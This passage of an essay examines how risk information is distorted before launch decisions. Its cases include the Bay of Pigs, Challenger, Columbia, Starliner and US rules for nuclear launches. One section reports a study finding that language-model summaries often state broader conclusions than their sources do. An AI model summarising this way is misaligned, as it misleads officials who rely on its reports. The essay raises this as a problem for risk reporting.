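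Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that tied phrases to odds. They started with eleven phrases, decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and cut the levels to five. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the table gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too, and would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. Kent conceded the point and gave up on printing the table in every estimate.

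A survey by another CIA author supported his worry. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues later ran experiments with phrases from international climate reports. They found that readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to the middle of the scale than intended, even with the official definitions available. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range was printed beside the phrase in the sentence.

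The National Intelligence Council eventually attached a key to its products, much as Kent had wanted. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 set seven probability bands for US analysts.

| Phrase | Kent's odds | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | No separate level | 80–95% |
| Probable or likely | 63–87% | 55–80% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% |
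| Probably not or unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | No separate level | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not, or almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% |

Neither scale is much use for launch risks, where the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million can determine who must sign off on the risk. The terms also conflict with those used in other fields. An intelligence analyst would describe a 3% chance as "almost no chance", while an assessor using the military's risk matrix would class a mishap with the same probability as "Probable". An official who reads both kinds of briefing has to remember which vocabulary each one uses.

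Wheaton (2008) notes in *What Do Words Of Estimative Probability Mean?* that many analysts prefer words to numbers because intelligence is imprecise and decision makers may misread a number. This concern is fair for a single figure such as "65%", which can look like a measurement, but less so for a range.

### The "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

In early 1961 the CIA was preparing to land Cuban exiles near the port of Trinidad, Cuba, to overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, evaluated the plan for Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense. In the last of their seventeen conclusions, they gave it "a fair chance of ultimate success" and thought it might contribute to Castro's fall even if it did not fully succeed at once.

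The other conclusions contained serious warnings. The Chiefs called the plans and personnel for supplying the force "marginal at best", and inadequate against even moderate, determined resistance. They expected that the Cuban Army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless there was a popular uprising or substantial reinforcement. Their information about the exiles' fighting ability was second- or third-hand, so they recommended sending a team of officers to assess it.

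The details behind these conclusions were worse. The ground force had about 826 men, of whom 18 had specific logistics jobs. It had not trained for amphibious landings, and no such training was scheduled. Castro had an army of 32,000 and a militia of at least 200,000, though the Chiefs doubted the militia's quality and thought the nearest army units were about 100 miles away.

Anyone who took only the last conclusion into a meeting would have left out most of this. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, which condenses the documents for historians, keeps the important condition that the fair chance applies if significant local support develops within the first two days. The Chiefs' final paragraph does not repeat that condition, though it refers to the plan's shortcomings.

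The word "success" was no clearer than "fair". According to a chronology posted by the A-Mark Foundation, the CIA said in a briefing on 30 January that the likelihood of success was "very high", but only for holding the first objective for a limited time. The Chiefs were favourable about initial military success and gave a fair chance of ultimate success, which they thought depended on politics. A listener who heard "very high" from one briefing and "fair" from another could easily have taken them for two opinions about the same outcome.

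David Gray, the general who led the evaluation, later told the journalist Peter Wyden, for a book published in 1979, that by "fair" his group had meant the odds of success were roughly 30 to 70. Other accounts put them at three to one against. If Gray remembered correctly, the Chiefs' staff thought the operation would probably fail but chose a word that many readers would take as mild encouragement.

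This evidence is fairly weak, because Gray was speaking many years after a famous failure, when a low figure made the evaluation look wiser, and the 1961 memorandum gives no odds. But the memorandum's wording did leave room for very different accounts afterwards. On the College of Wooster's reading, a later narrative by Lyman Lemnitzer, the Chiefs' chairman, stressed that they had never explicitly said they expected success. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, wrote in a draft that Kennedy had heard of a good fighting chance "and no more".

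The planners also moved the landing from Trinidad to the Bay of Pigs, where the exiles went ashore in April and Castro's forces defeated them within three days. The phrase therefore described an earlier plan. A figure of 30% might have made Kennedy hesitate, but nobody can know, and the figure would have needed updating once the plan changed.

### How the foam became an accepted risk

The loss of Columbia involved several of these problems at once. On Columbia's last flight, foam came off a ramp on the left side of the fuel tank, where the tank joined the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. Foam had come off the same ramp on at least six earlier Shuttle flights. NASA had noticed four of these earlier cases, the most recent in October 2002.

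The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced what happened to that finding. A group that studied launch photographs recommended classing the October loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, which meant that someone had to resolve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. NASA had given that label to every earlier loss it knew of from this spot. This time managers assigned an "action" instead and asked the fuel tank project to find the cause by 5 December, although the next Shuttle was due to fly on 10 November. The deadline was then moved to after Columbia's flight as well.

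At the next flight's readiness review, on 31 October, the tank project's manager presented two slides on the foam, concluding that the tank was safe to fly, with no new concerns and no added risk. One reason given was that the ramp's design had not changed, but it had. Another was that experienced workers had applied the foam, but that did nothing to stop it coming off again. A third was that the probability of losing foam was no higher or lower than before. The Board pointed out that this could equally have read "just as high" as before.

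NASA's safety office estimated a 99% probability that foam would not come off the same area. It counted losses over only 61 flights, which excluded three earlier losses that NASA knew about. It also treated the right-hand ramp as equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had ever seen it do so. One loss in 61 flights with two ramps each is about 0.8%, which presumably explains the 99%. The Board found seven losses, including one on Columbia's last flight, in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, a rate of about 10%.

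The Board called the safety office's calculation a sleight of hand, but an honest error with the same denominator would have misled the review just as badly. A percentage avoids the ambiguity of "serious possibility", but an official who receives it without the count behind it cannot see what the assessor left out.

After questions from NASA's head of safety, the review's participants changed the foam's status from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". By NASA's definitions, the first label meant that the problem posed no threat to the crew or vehicle, and the second meant a known threat that was unlikely to recur. The second label was a poor fit because the problem happened on about one flight in ten. Although the new label was more serious, engineers made no design change and did not update the hazard report.

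Programme rules required readiness reviews to discuss anomalies but not "actions". The October loss had been classified as an "action" at an earlier meeting, so it was left out of Columbia's own readiness review without anyone there having to suppress it.

### Sixteen days in orbit

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and foam from the same ramp hit its left wing. Analysts found the strike on film the next day. According to a NASA case study (2013), a contractor's engineers classed the strike as "out-of-family", meaning it was outside previous experience and therefore more worrying than earlier strikes.

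Another group of engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater. Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, later analysed one of their slides, and the Board published his analysis in its report. The slide's title suggested that the test data showed "conservatism", meaning that the model tended to overstate how far debris would penetrate the heat-resistant tiles. This reassurance depended on tests with much smaller debris. Near the bottom of the slide, in one of the smallest lines, the engineers gave the volume of the foam ramp as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches of the test piece.

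Tufte also noticed that the slide used versions of the word "significant" five times, with quite different meanings. The manager who summarised the analysis for the mission's leaders mentioned a lot of uncertainty, but that caveat fits almost any analysis. If they had heard "640 times outside the test data", they would have known how little to trust this one. In findings reprinted by Spaceflight Now, the Board concluded that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for judging this kind of damage.

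Pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes might have settled the question. The Board counted three requests for them by engineers or managers, and at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, according to an account in Spaceflight Now. Bob Page, from the launch-photograph group, made the first request. He took it to Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager who had a Top Secret clearance and knew how to ask the military. Hale agreed, and pursued the request on the fifth day of the flight.

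Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, then asked other managers whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures. She did not hear of one and ended the effort. The engineers analysing the damage did want pictures, but their request had gone through their engineering managers instead of the mission's own chain of command. Neither group had heard the other's reasons. The mission's managers saw the lack of a formal requirement as a sign that nobody really needed the pictures, while the engineers thought the cancellation was a decision on their request.

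A judgement can be lost between one generation of managers and the next, as well as on its way up. NASA had handled a similar problem differently in 1988. When film showed debris hitting the Shuttle Atlantis, Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. After landing, engineers counted 707 marks on the orbiter and found a missing tile, and the commander thought that a thick aluminium plate underneath might have prevented a burn-through. Columbia carried no robotic arm on its last flight, which made outside pictures more important. The Board concluded that, fourteen years after the Atlantis flight, the programme had failed to remember its lesson.

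### Summaries written by AI models

A language model can now write the half page that the valve engineers' manager wrote. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models gave broader conclusions than the original texts, even when asked to be accurate. Three of them, including ChatGPT-4o, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries written by people.

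Those models are old by late-2026 standards, and the rates may well be different now. The type of error is still worth watching for because it is especially harmful in risk reports. Changing "Two of these 40 valves closed late" to "5% of valves close late when cold" turns a test result into a claim about every valve, including the flight valves from another batch. A reader would probably find the second version clearer.

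Using the same model at every level could also make omissions more alike. Two managers with different backgrounds will sometimes catch each other's omissions, but a model that drops batch numbers from one team's report will probably drop them from the next team's too. However, a model can easily attach the original test record to each line of a briefing, so that the official can check the few lines that matter most.

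Sending the final wording back to the assessor before the official sees it is a quick check, whether a person or a model wrote the summary. The valve engineers would have needed about a minute to object to the word "closed".

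## How incentives and schedule pressure change what is reported

Summaries lose information even when nobody has a stake in the finding, but when a finding is unwelcome, people also have reasons to soften or withhold it. If someone sent the final briefing back to the valve engineers, for example, they could object to the word "closed". They might decide not to, because their manager has a launch date to meet and reopening an item makes trouble for people they work with every day.

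### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Psychologists call this reluctance the MUM effect, short for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it in 1970 after an experiment in which participants had to tell another student about a phone call. Participants tended to mention that the call brought good news, but when the news was bad, they more often mentioned only the call. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to rule out other explanations, such as an existing relationship between the two people or an obvious punishment for the messenger.

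*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which people could pass on news without meeting the recipient. The researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, and counted how many strangers sent them on. Strangers sent on more of the postcards with good news than with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. This suggests that a message's importance does not overcome people's reluctance to pass on bad news.

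A later experiment with 309 participants found the same reluctance to pass on bad news whether the recipient got in touch face to face, by text message or by email. The researchers thought that a private fear of distressing the recipient explained this reluctance better than concern for appearances. If they are right, a manager who promises not to punish messengers will remove only part of it.

Studies inside organisations are closer to a launch decision, though they show correlations, not causes. In 1962 William Read compared 52 pairs of managers and their bosses in three companies. The more a manager wanted promotion, the less accurately the boss understood that manager's problems (a correlation of about −0.4), and the link was weaker where the manager trusted the boss. In 2007 Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace published a survey of software project managers about their own status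 reports. The managers' answers implied bias in about 60% of the reports, and the bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Failed software projects rarely cause deaths, so the rate of bias in reports about a rocket could be quite different.

Officials have to judge what it means when they hear of no problems. In an illustrative chain, each of four levels passes a serious finding upward 80% of the time, so about 41% of such findings reach the top. If one component in ten has a serious problem, hearing nothing about a component should lower an official's estimate of the chance of a problem only from 10% to about 6%.

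### An adviser with a stake in the answer

The MUM effect can occur without a conflict of interest. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what happens when there is one. An adviser privately knows a fact and sends a message about it to a decision maker, who then acts. The message affects the two sides only through the decision, the decision maker cannot check it, and both sides know exactly how far their interests differ.

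In the model's standard case, the fact is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose it measures how risky a launch is, and an official must choose how much precaution to take on the same scale. The official wants precaution equal to the risk, while the programme office wants slightly less, by an amount *b* called the bias. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the precaution chosen and the precaution it wants. With a bias of 0.05 and a true risk of 0.60, the official wants 0.60 and the office wants 0.55.

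Exact reports quickly become meaningless. If the official took numbers at face value, the office would report 0.55 when the risk was 0.60. The official would expect this and add 0.05 back. The office would expect the correction and report 0.50, and so on.

Vague risk reports can remain credible even when the office making them wants less precaution than the official who receives them. If the office can report only "low" or "high", it cannot understate the risk slightly. It would have to call a high risk "low", and the official would then take less precaution than even the office wants.

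When the risk is on the boundary between two categories, the office must therefore be equally happy with either message, so the precaution it wants must be halfway between the official's two responses. Because the official responds to each category with its midpoint, each category must then be 4*b* wider than the next one up. With *N* categories, the narrowest has width (1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1)) / *N*, which must be positive.

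For a bias of 0.05, *N*(*N* − 1) must therefore be less than 10. Three categories give 6 and four give 12, so the office can send at most three distinguishable messages. For a bias of 0.25, *N*(*N* − 1) must be less than 2. Two categories give exactly 2, so only one category is possible and the official learns nothing from the message.

| Message (bias 0.05) | True risk it covers | Precaution the official takes |
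|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| "Medium" | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| "High" | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

"Low" is the vaguest message, since it covers more than half the scale. "High" is narrow and believable, because an office that wants less precaution has no reason to exaggerate the risk. The official's typical error (the root mean square) is about 0.13, more than twice the bias that caused it. The vagueness also hurts the office, which would be better off if it could commit to honest reporting in advance. Once it knows the risk, though, it would rather understate it.

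When a programme office reports on itself, an official who finds the reports vague may ask for ten risk levels instead of three. In the model this achieves nothing, because the office will use the ten labels to convey only three meanings. The official would do better to let the office decide, and accept 0.05 too little precaution, than to decide from its reports. Officials who sign whatever reaches them are in effect letting the office decide. This is tolerable when the office's bias is small, but a slipping schedule can increase the bias without the official noticing.

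The model fits engineering badly in one important way, because engineers can usually show their evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with the 1981 approach of Grossman and Milgrom, in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie about it. An official can then get advisers to disclose their evidence by treating anything missing as bad news. The programme with the best results will show them, which makes the next best look bad unless it does the same, and the same pressure then applies to each weaker programme in turn. But this works only if the official knows what evidence to ask for, which the official in the valve example did not.

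Crawford and Sobel also assume that the adviser knows the truth. Programme managers often believe their own optimistic reports, and then there may be no hidden information for the official to uncover. People still argue over whether managers withheld what they knew before Challenger's last flight or believed what they reported.

### The burden of proof before Challenger

The four levels of formal readiness review for Challenger's launch were complete by the evening of 27 January 1986. The reviews had produced several inches of paper, in which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no mention of problems with the booster seals. These rubber O-rings keep hot gas from escaping through the joints between booster segments.

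The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. and linked Thiokol's engineers in Utah with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rubber, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The main seal would then take longer to move into place. The backup seal could still stop a leak in the first fraction of a second after ignition, but it might not after that.

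Boisjoly's best evidence came from a launch in January 1985, when the seals were at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest so far. Soot had blown past the main seals and blackened the grease behind them over wide arcs. But someone on the call pointed out that soot had also got past a seal in October 1985, at 75 degrees. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had been much worse. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber sprang back.

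Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, answered that no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints and that the Shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing rules. Thiokol was proposing a new 53-degree limit the night before a launch, and NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. To him it seemed natural that the people who wanted the new limit should justify it.

Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, testified that NASA's Marshall centre had always made the company defend its readiness to fly. Boisjoly recalled a colleague saying that this time they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was unsafe to fly.

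When the evidence is inconclusive, whoever sets the burden of proof largely decides the outcome. Thiokol could not show whether the seals would work or fail in the mid-twenties Fahrenheit. The usual rule required proof that they would work, so the launch would have waited. Under the reversed rule, which required proof that they would fail, the launch went ahead. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that it was impossible to prove the seals would fail. Five of them held on the day, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

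The participants disagreed about how much pressure there was. Hardy, the Marshall engineer who had called himself appalled, said the questions were penetrating but normal, and that nobody was stopped from speaking. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Thiokol itself asked for the private discussion. Jerry Mason, the company's most senior manager in the room, said NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him. But Lund said Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed. During the private discussion, Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

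When the call resumed, Thiokol's managers recommended launching and described the data as inconclusive. Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody answered, although Boisjoly and Thompson had been objecting all evening. Boisjoly later said that he felt "badly defeated" and saw no point in doing more. Anyone at NASA who had missed the earlier argument could easily have mistaken the silence for agreement. The commission noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative.

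Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, was still arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. He told them he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had let the boosters fly outside their qualified range. He then raised two other reasons for delay, ice on the launch pad and rough weather where ships would recover the boosters. When Mulloy called Aldrich, the programme manager, late that night, they discussed the recovery weather but not the seals, because a written launch criterion required them to discuss the weather.

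### A probability that nobody had worked out

Boisjoly had no number, but there was enough data to calculate a rough one. The discussion that night had compared only flights with damaged seals, and because these included a warm October flight as well as a cold January one, damage seemed unrelated to temperature. The commission later included the flights without damage. Heat or soot had affected the seals on only three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above, but on all four flights at 63 degrees or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven affected would be about one in 300.

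In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. They used logistic regression to fit a curve showing how the chance of seal damage changed with temperature across 23 earlier flights. They then combined the result with estimates of how often a damaged seal would lead to disaster. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31 degrees, and that waiting for 60 degrees would have cut it to about 2%.

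These figures are less reliable than they look, because the curve extends 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data and the statisticians already knew the outcome. Still, an official who heard "perhaps one in eight, with a lot of uncertainty" would have had a very different basis for deciding than one who heard nothing or was told that the data were inconclusive.

Even the estimate for a warm day was about 2,000 times the figure some NASA managers used for the whole Shuttle. Feynman reported in "Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle", an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to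 lose only one. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

In his 1988 memoir, Feynman described asking three engineers and Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's Shuttle office, to write down the chance that an engine failure would end a flight. The engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. Lovingood wrote that he couldn't quantify it, and when pressed gave 1 in 100,000. Yet he had wanted to warn Aldrich about the seals the night before the Challenger launch, so an optimistic estimate of the overall risk evidently didn't stop him from taking a particular warning seriously.

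Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to reassure the government and protect NASA's funding, or that they may have sincerely believed it, which would mean communication between them and their engineers was very poor.

### Normalisation of deviance, pressure or misconduct

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the people who reported the risk as acceptable sincerely believed it was. She attributed this to what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to accept as normal something its own standards once ruled out.

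The Shuttle's booster seals were not supposed to erode. When one eroded on the second flight, in 1981, engineers studied the damage, calculated that there was still a margin, and recommended flying again. The next flights came back safely, and some erosion came to be expected. When worse damage appeared, the engineers compared it with the erosion they had come to expect instead of with the original design. At each step they followed the rules and gave technical reasons. According to Vaughan, schedule pressure also mattered, but by then it was part of how people thought, so nobody had to give an order.

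The commission found that Thiokol's managers and Marshall's project managers believed they had ample margin to fly with some erosion. Boisjoly testified that one of his main charts that night gave the reasons for continuing to fly as well as his worries, so the engineers were arguing partly against a case they had helped to make.

Other accounts put more weight on pressure or misconduct. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also rejected Mulloy's claim that everyone had been told about the seals in the readiness reviews. McDonald's memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), is much harsher on the managers than Vaughan is.

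Vaughan's account seems strongest for the years before 1986, where it explains how competent people could keep approving flights despite a worsening problem, without hiding it from themselves. It explains the night before the launch less well, because by then the engineers who knew the seals best no longer accepted the problem as normal. They recommended against launching, their customer objected strongly, and within a couple of hours their managers had changed the recommendation.

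Punishing people who conceal a risk won't help much when people sincerely believe the risk is small. A written limit set before the first flight might help, provided that only someone outside the programme could relax it. Seal erosion beyond the limit would then stop the flights, no matter how many earlier ones had returned safely. The foam strikes before the loss of Columbia followed much the same pattern as the seal erosion, even though NASA had had 17 years to learn from Challenger.

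### The Starliner crew flight

In 2014 NASA paid two companies to develop spacecraft that would carry astronauts to the International Space Station, so that if one was delayed it could use the other. SpaceX has flown crews since 2020. Boeing's Starliner first carried a crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station, and the astronauts temporarily lost full control of it. Controllers and crew recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked. After a summer of argument, NASA brought it back without a crew in September, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX craft in March 2025.

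A NASA investigation team set up in February 2025 interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. NASA published the team's 312-page report on 19 February 2026, with many technical details blacked out. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes the investigators at length on how managers treated risk. Starliner's thrusters had also failed on both of its uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. Tests before the first of those flights had suggested that the thrusters could get hotter than they were qualified for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight anyway, and the investigators concluded that it had done so by "effectively mischaracterizing the severity and operational impact" of the heat problem.

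Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said that investigations of the earlier Starliner flights had often stopped short of the direct cause. Engineers then applied a fix, or managers accepted the problem as an unexplained anomaly. This looks much like normalisation of deviance, except that NASA had far less data than on the Shuttle's seals. According to a passage quoted in Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner*, the contract did not allow NASA's teams to give feedback during key design phases or insist that Boeing resolve the feedback they did submit.

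One Starliner flaw reached the decision makers very late because nobody had found it sooner. The spacecraft was supposed to be able to leave orbit even after two failures in its propulsion system, but it could not. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) quotes the investigators' finding that the flaw had existed since early development, but that nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch. Different incentives would not have made people report a flaw they hadn't found, though more time or closer oversight might have helped them find it.

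The investigators also found that, in the five years before the crewed flight, the programme had spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. Under such schedule pressure, an eight-month test campaign will hardly ever seem to fit, even if the repeated delays eventually add up to years. The investigators wrote that always being close to a launch date had restricted risk-reduction work and worn people out.

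Dissent seems to have been hardest while the spacecraft was docked and NASA was deciding how to bring the crew home. Some interviewees felt they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Others thought managers in NASA's Commercial Crew Program and at Boeing presented data so optimistically that it amounted to lobbying. One compared holding an opposing view to "pushing a rock uphill". Another, quoted in a passage reprinted by Roberto (2026), recalled colleagues who had given up and said "Why bother?"

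Several people described yelling in meetings. Meetings had no published agenda, so staff went to every one in case the crew's return was decided there. NASA teams outside the programme felt shut out of critical decisions, while the programme's own staff felt overwhelmed by outside input, and both complaints could well be true.

But the dissenters got the outcome they wanted when NASA sent Starliner home without its crew. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the investigators called the flight "ultimately successful in preserving crew safety". Another thruster failed during the return, and if the one remaining backup for that axis had also failed, anyone aboard would have died. Unlike the engineers in Utah in 1986, the doubters had months to make their case, a second spacecraft for the crew, and somewhere for the crew to wait.

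Interviews conducted months after a bitter dispute are imperfect evidence, because people tend to remember best the meetings in which they lost. The political setting is also a reason for some caution, since Isaacman had flown twice on SpaceX's competing spacecraft and was criticising decisions made under his predecessors. However, the investigators finished their report in November 2025, before he took office.

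### Why NASA did not call it a mishap

NASA's most serious class of accident, a Type A mishap, includes any unexpected loss of controlled flight and any failure costing $2 million or more. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), Starliner's crewed test flight exceeded the cost threshold about a hundredfold. Yet NASA did not classify it as a Type A mishap until it published the report on the flight, 20 months after the thrusters failed. After Starliner's uncrewed flight in 2019, by contrast, NASA had declared a "high visibility close call", a lesser category that also leads to an investigation.

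NASA's rules left room to delay classifying the Starliner incident as a mishap. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* quotes the definition of a high visibility close call, which depends on whether senior leaders judge an incident to have enough programmatic impact or public interest. In the summer of 2024, managers were still publicly planning to bring the astronauts home on Starliner. Declaring a mishap would have undercut that plan and brought in investigators from outside the teams involved. Isaacman said in a statement released by NASA (2026) that the goal of having two crew providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the flight. That goal seems likely to have affected the classification as well.

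The missing label also confused the decision about the crew by leaving the burden of proof in doubt, as it had been before the Challenger launch 38 years earlier. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, said NASA could have started from either of two positions. It could treat Starliner as safe for the return unless someone found a reason to think otherwise, or rule it out until engineers were sure that the thrusters would not fail again. Precourt said that many of those involved believed NASA had chosen the first, more permissive position. He thought a prompt declaration would have made clear who was deciding and from which position.

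The panel was slow to reach this view. Its report on 2024 commended NASA's handling of the flight, according to Tribou (2025), in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. The panel now wants unambiguous rules that require a declaration whenever an event in flight affects the safety of the crew or spacecraft. Such rules would take the choice away from managers who have an interest in how serious the event looks.

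Boeing did not take part in NASA's press conference. In a written statement, it thanked NASA for a thorough investigation and did not dispute the findings. It said that in the 18 months since the flight it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and "significant cultural changes", and that it remained committed to having two crew providers. The investigators had named that goal as one of three root causes, because it had led the programme to accept more risk.

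Zimmerman, who writes about the space industry, argues that the investigators blamed the contract too much and Boeing too little. SpaceX produced a working spacecraft under the same commercial programme, so hands-off oversight can't be the whole explanation. But NASA could not have known in advance which company would need closer supervision, and the contract limited what the agency could learn.

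At the time of the report, NASA was still planning an uncrewed Starliner flight for as early as April 2026. Isaacman said he did not want "endless target launch dates" that the agency could not meet. In late June, Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reported that the flight had no date and could be as much as a year away.

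## Independent reviewers who report outside the programme

When a programme office has reasons to understate its own risks, the obvious remedy is to have outsiders check its work. Outsiders usually lose little from a delay, so they have less reason to soften their findings. But they may still depend on the programme for data, models and time, and the official who decides on the launch may be free to ignore them. US launches of nuclear material are a useful example because presidents have required outside review of them for decades and the current rules changed what the reviewers do.

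### The rules for launching nuclear material

Spacecraft that travel too far from the Sun for solar panels usually get their electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium, and a few designs use a small reactor. If the rocket fails, or the spacecraft falls back to Earth, radioactive material could reach the public.

In August 2019 President Trump set out a new launch approval process in the memorandum *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (White House, 2019), known as NSPM-20. The sponsoring agency, such as NASA, must have a safety analysis report prepared for each mission. Analysts estimate how likely an accident is and how much radiation the worst-exposed member of the public would receive. The memorandum gives guidelines for judging these estimates.

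| Dose to any member of the public | Chance should not exceed |
|---|---|
| More than 25 millirem, less than 5 rem | 1 in 100 |
| 5 to 25 rem | 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 25 rem | 1 in 100,000 |

For comparison, 25 millirem is about a month of natural background radiation in the United States, and 5 rem is the yearly limit for American radiation workers.

Three tiers determine who authorises a government launch. The quantity limit is a multiple of A2, the amount of a radioactive material that international transport rules allow in an ordinary protective package.

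| Tier | What puts a launch in it | Who authorises it | Board review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive sources of up to 100,000 times A2 | Head of the sponsoring agency | No |
| II | A larger quantity; or a chance of at least 1 in a million that someone receives 5 to 25 rem; or a reactor using low-enriched uranium (under 20% uranium-235) | Head of the sponsoring agency | Yes |
| III | A chance of at least 1 in a million that someone receives more than 25 rem; or a reactor using any other fuel | The President, or in most cases the director of the White House science office | Yes |

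The threshold for referring a launch to the White House is ten times stricter than the safety guideline for the same dose. A mission with a 1 in 300,000 chance of giving someone more than 25 rem meets the guideline but still needs White House approval. Requests from the military and the intelligence agencies go to the President through the national security adviser.

The Secretary of Transportation licenses commercial launches in every tier, and the review board examines one only if the Secretary asks. The same spacecraft could therefore need White House approval if NASA launched it, but not if a company did.

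The reviewers belong to the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board, a standing body with members from NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and four government departments. They look for gaps in the safety analysis and send their evaluation to the head of the sponsoring agency.

The tier partly depends on the mission's own estimates, which creates the same boundary problem as in the military's risk matrix. For a small plutonium source, the board reviews the mission if the estimated chance of a 5 rem dose is 1 in 900,000, but not if it is 1 in 1.1 million. As a check, NASA's *Nuclear Flight Safety* (2022), which applies the memorandum within the agency, requires the agency's safety chief to agree to the tier each time the part of NASA that runs the mission proposes it, which happens at up to three stages.

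The final briefing is also well designed. For a Tier II launch, the mission's managers, the people who prepared the safety analysis and the review board brief the NASA Administrator. The authorising official can therefore question the assessors directly, which the official in the valve example could not do. The safety report must also include a short summary giving the chance of a dose above 5 rem and the number of people who might receive one.

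### A reactor bound for Mars

NASA plans to send three small helicopters to Mars on Space Reactor-1 Freedom (SR-1), a spacecraft with electric thrusters powered partly by a fission reactor. Nuclear News' *NASA announces plan for space nuclear propulsion by 2028* (2026) gives December 2028 as the launch date.

Any reactor puts a mission in Tier II or above. A Macedonian news report, Независен Весник's *НАСА ќе го лансира првото нуклеарно вселенско летало на Марс во 2028*, describes the fuel as high-assay low-enriched uranium, which is below the 20% enrichment limit. If that is right, SR-1 belongs in Tier II unless the safety analysis finds at least a 1 in a million chance of a dose above 25 rem. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive. More dangerous substances build up once the reactor is running, and according to the same report it should start within 48 hours of launch.

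Counting back from December 2028 under NASA's rules gives these deadlines.

| Step | Months before launch | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis report complete | 12 | December 2027 |
| Review board's evaluation complete | 9 | March 2028 |
| Request for authorisation | 7 | May 2028 |

The board starts work well before the final report arrives, but has only about three months to finish after it does. The design is still changing. After a major review in October 2026, NASA was still deciding the reactor's power and how long it would run, both of which affect how much radioactive material it will contain. Missing the Mars launch window would delay the mission by about two years, so if the analysis runs late, people will be tempted to shorten the board's review. NASA's nuclear safety rules also expire in February 2027, so the agency will have to renew or replace them during this process.

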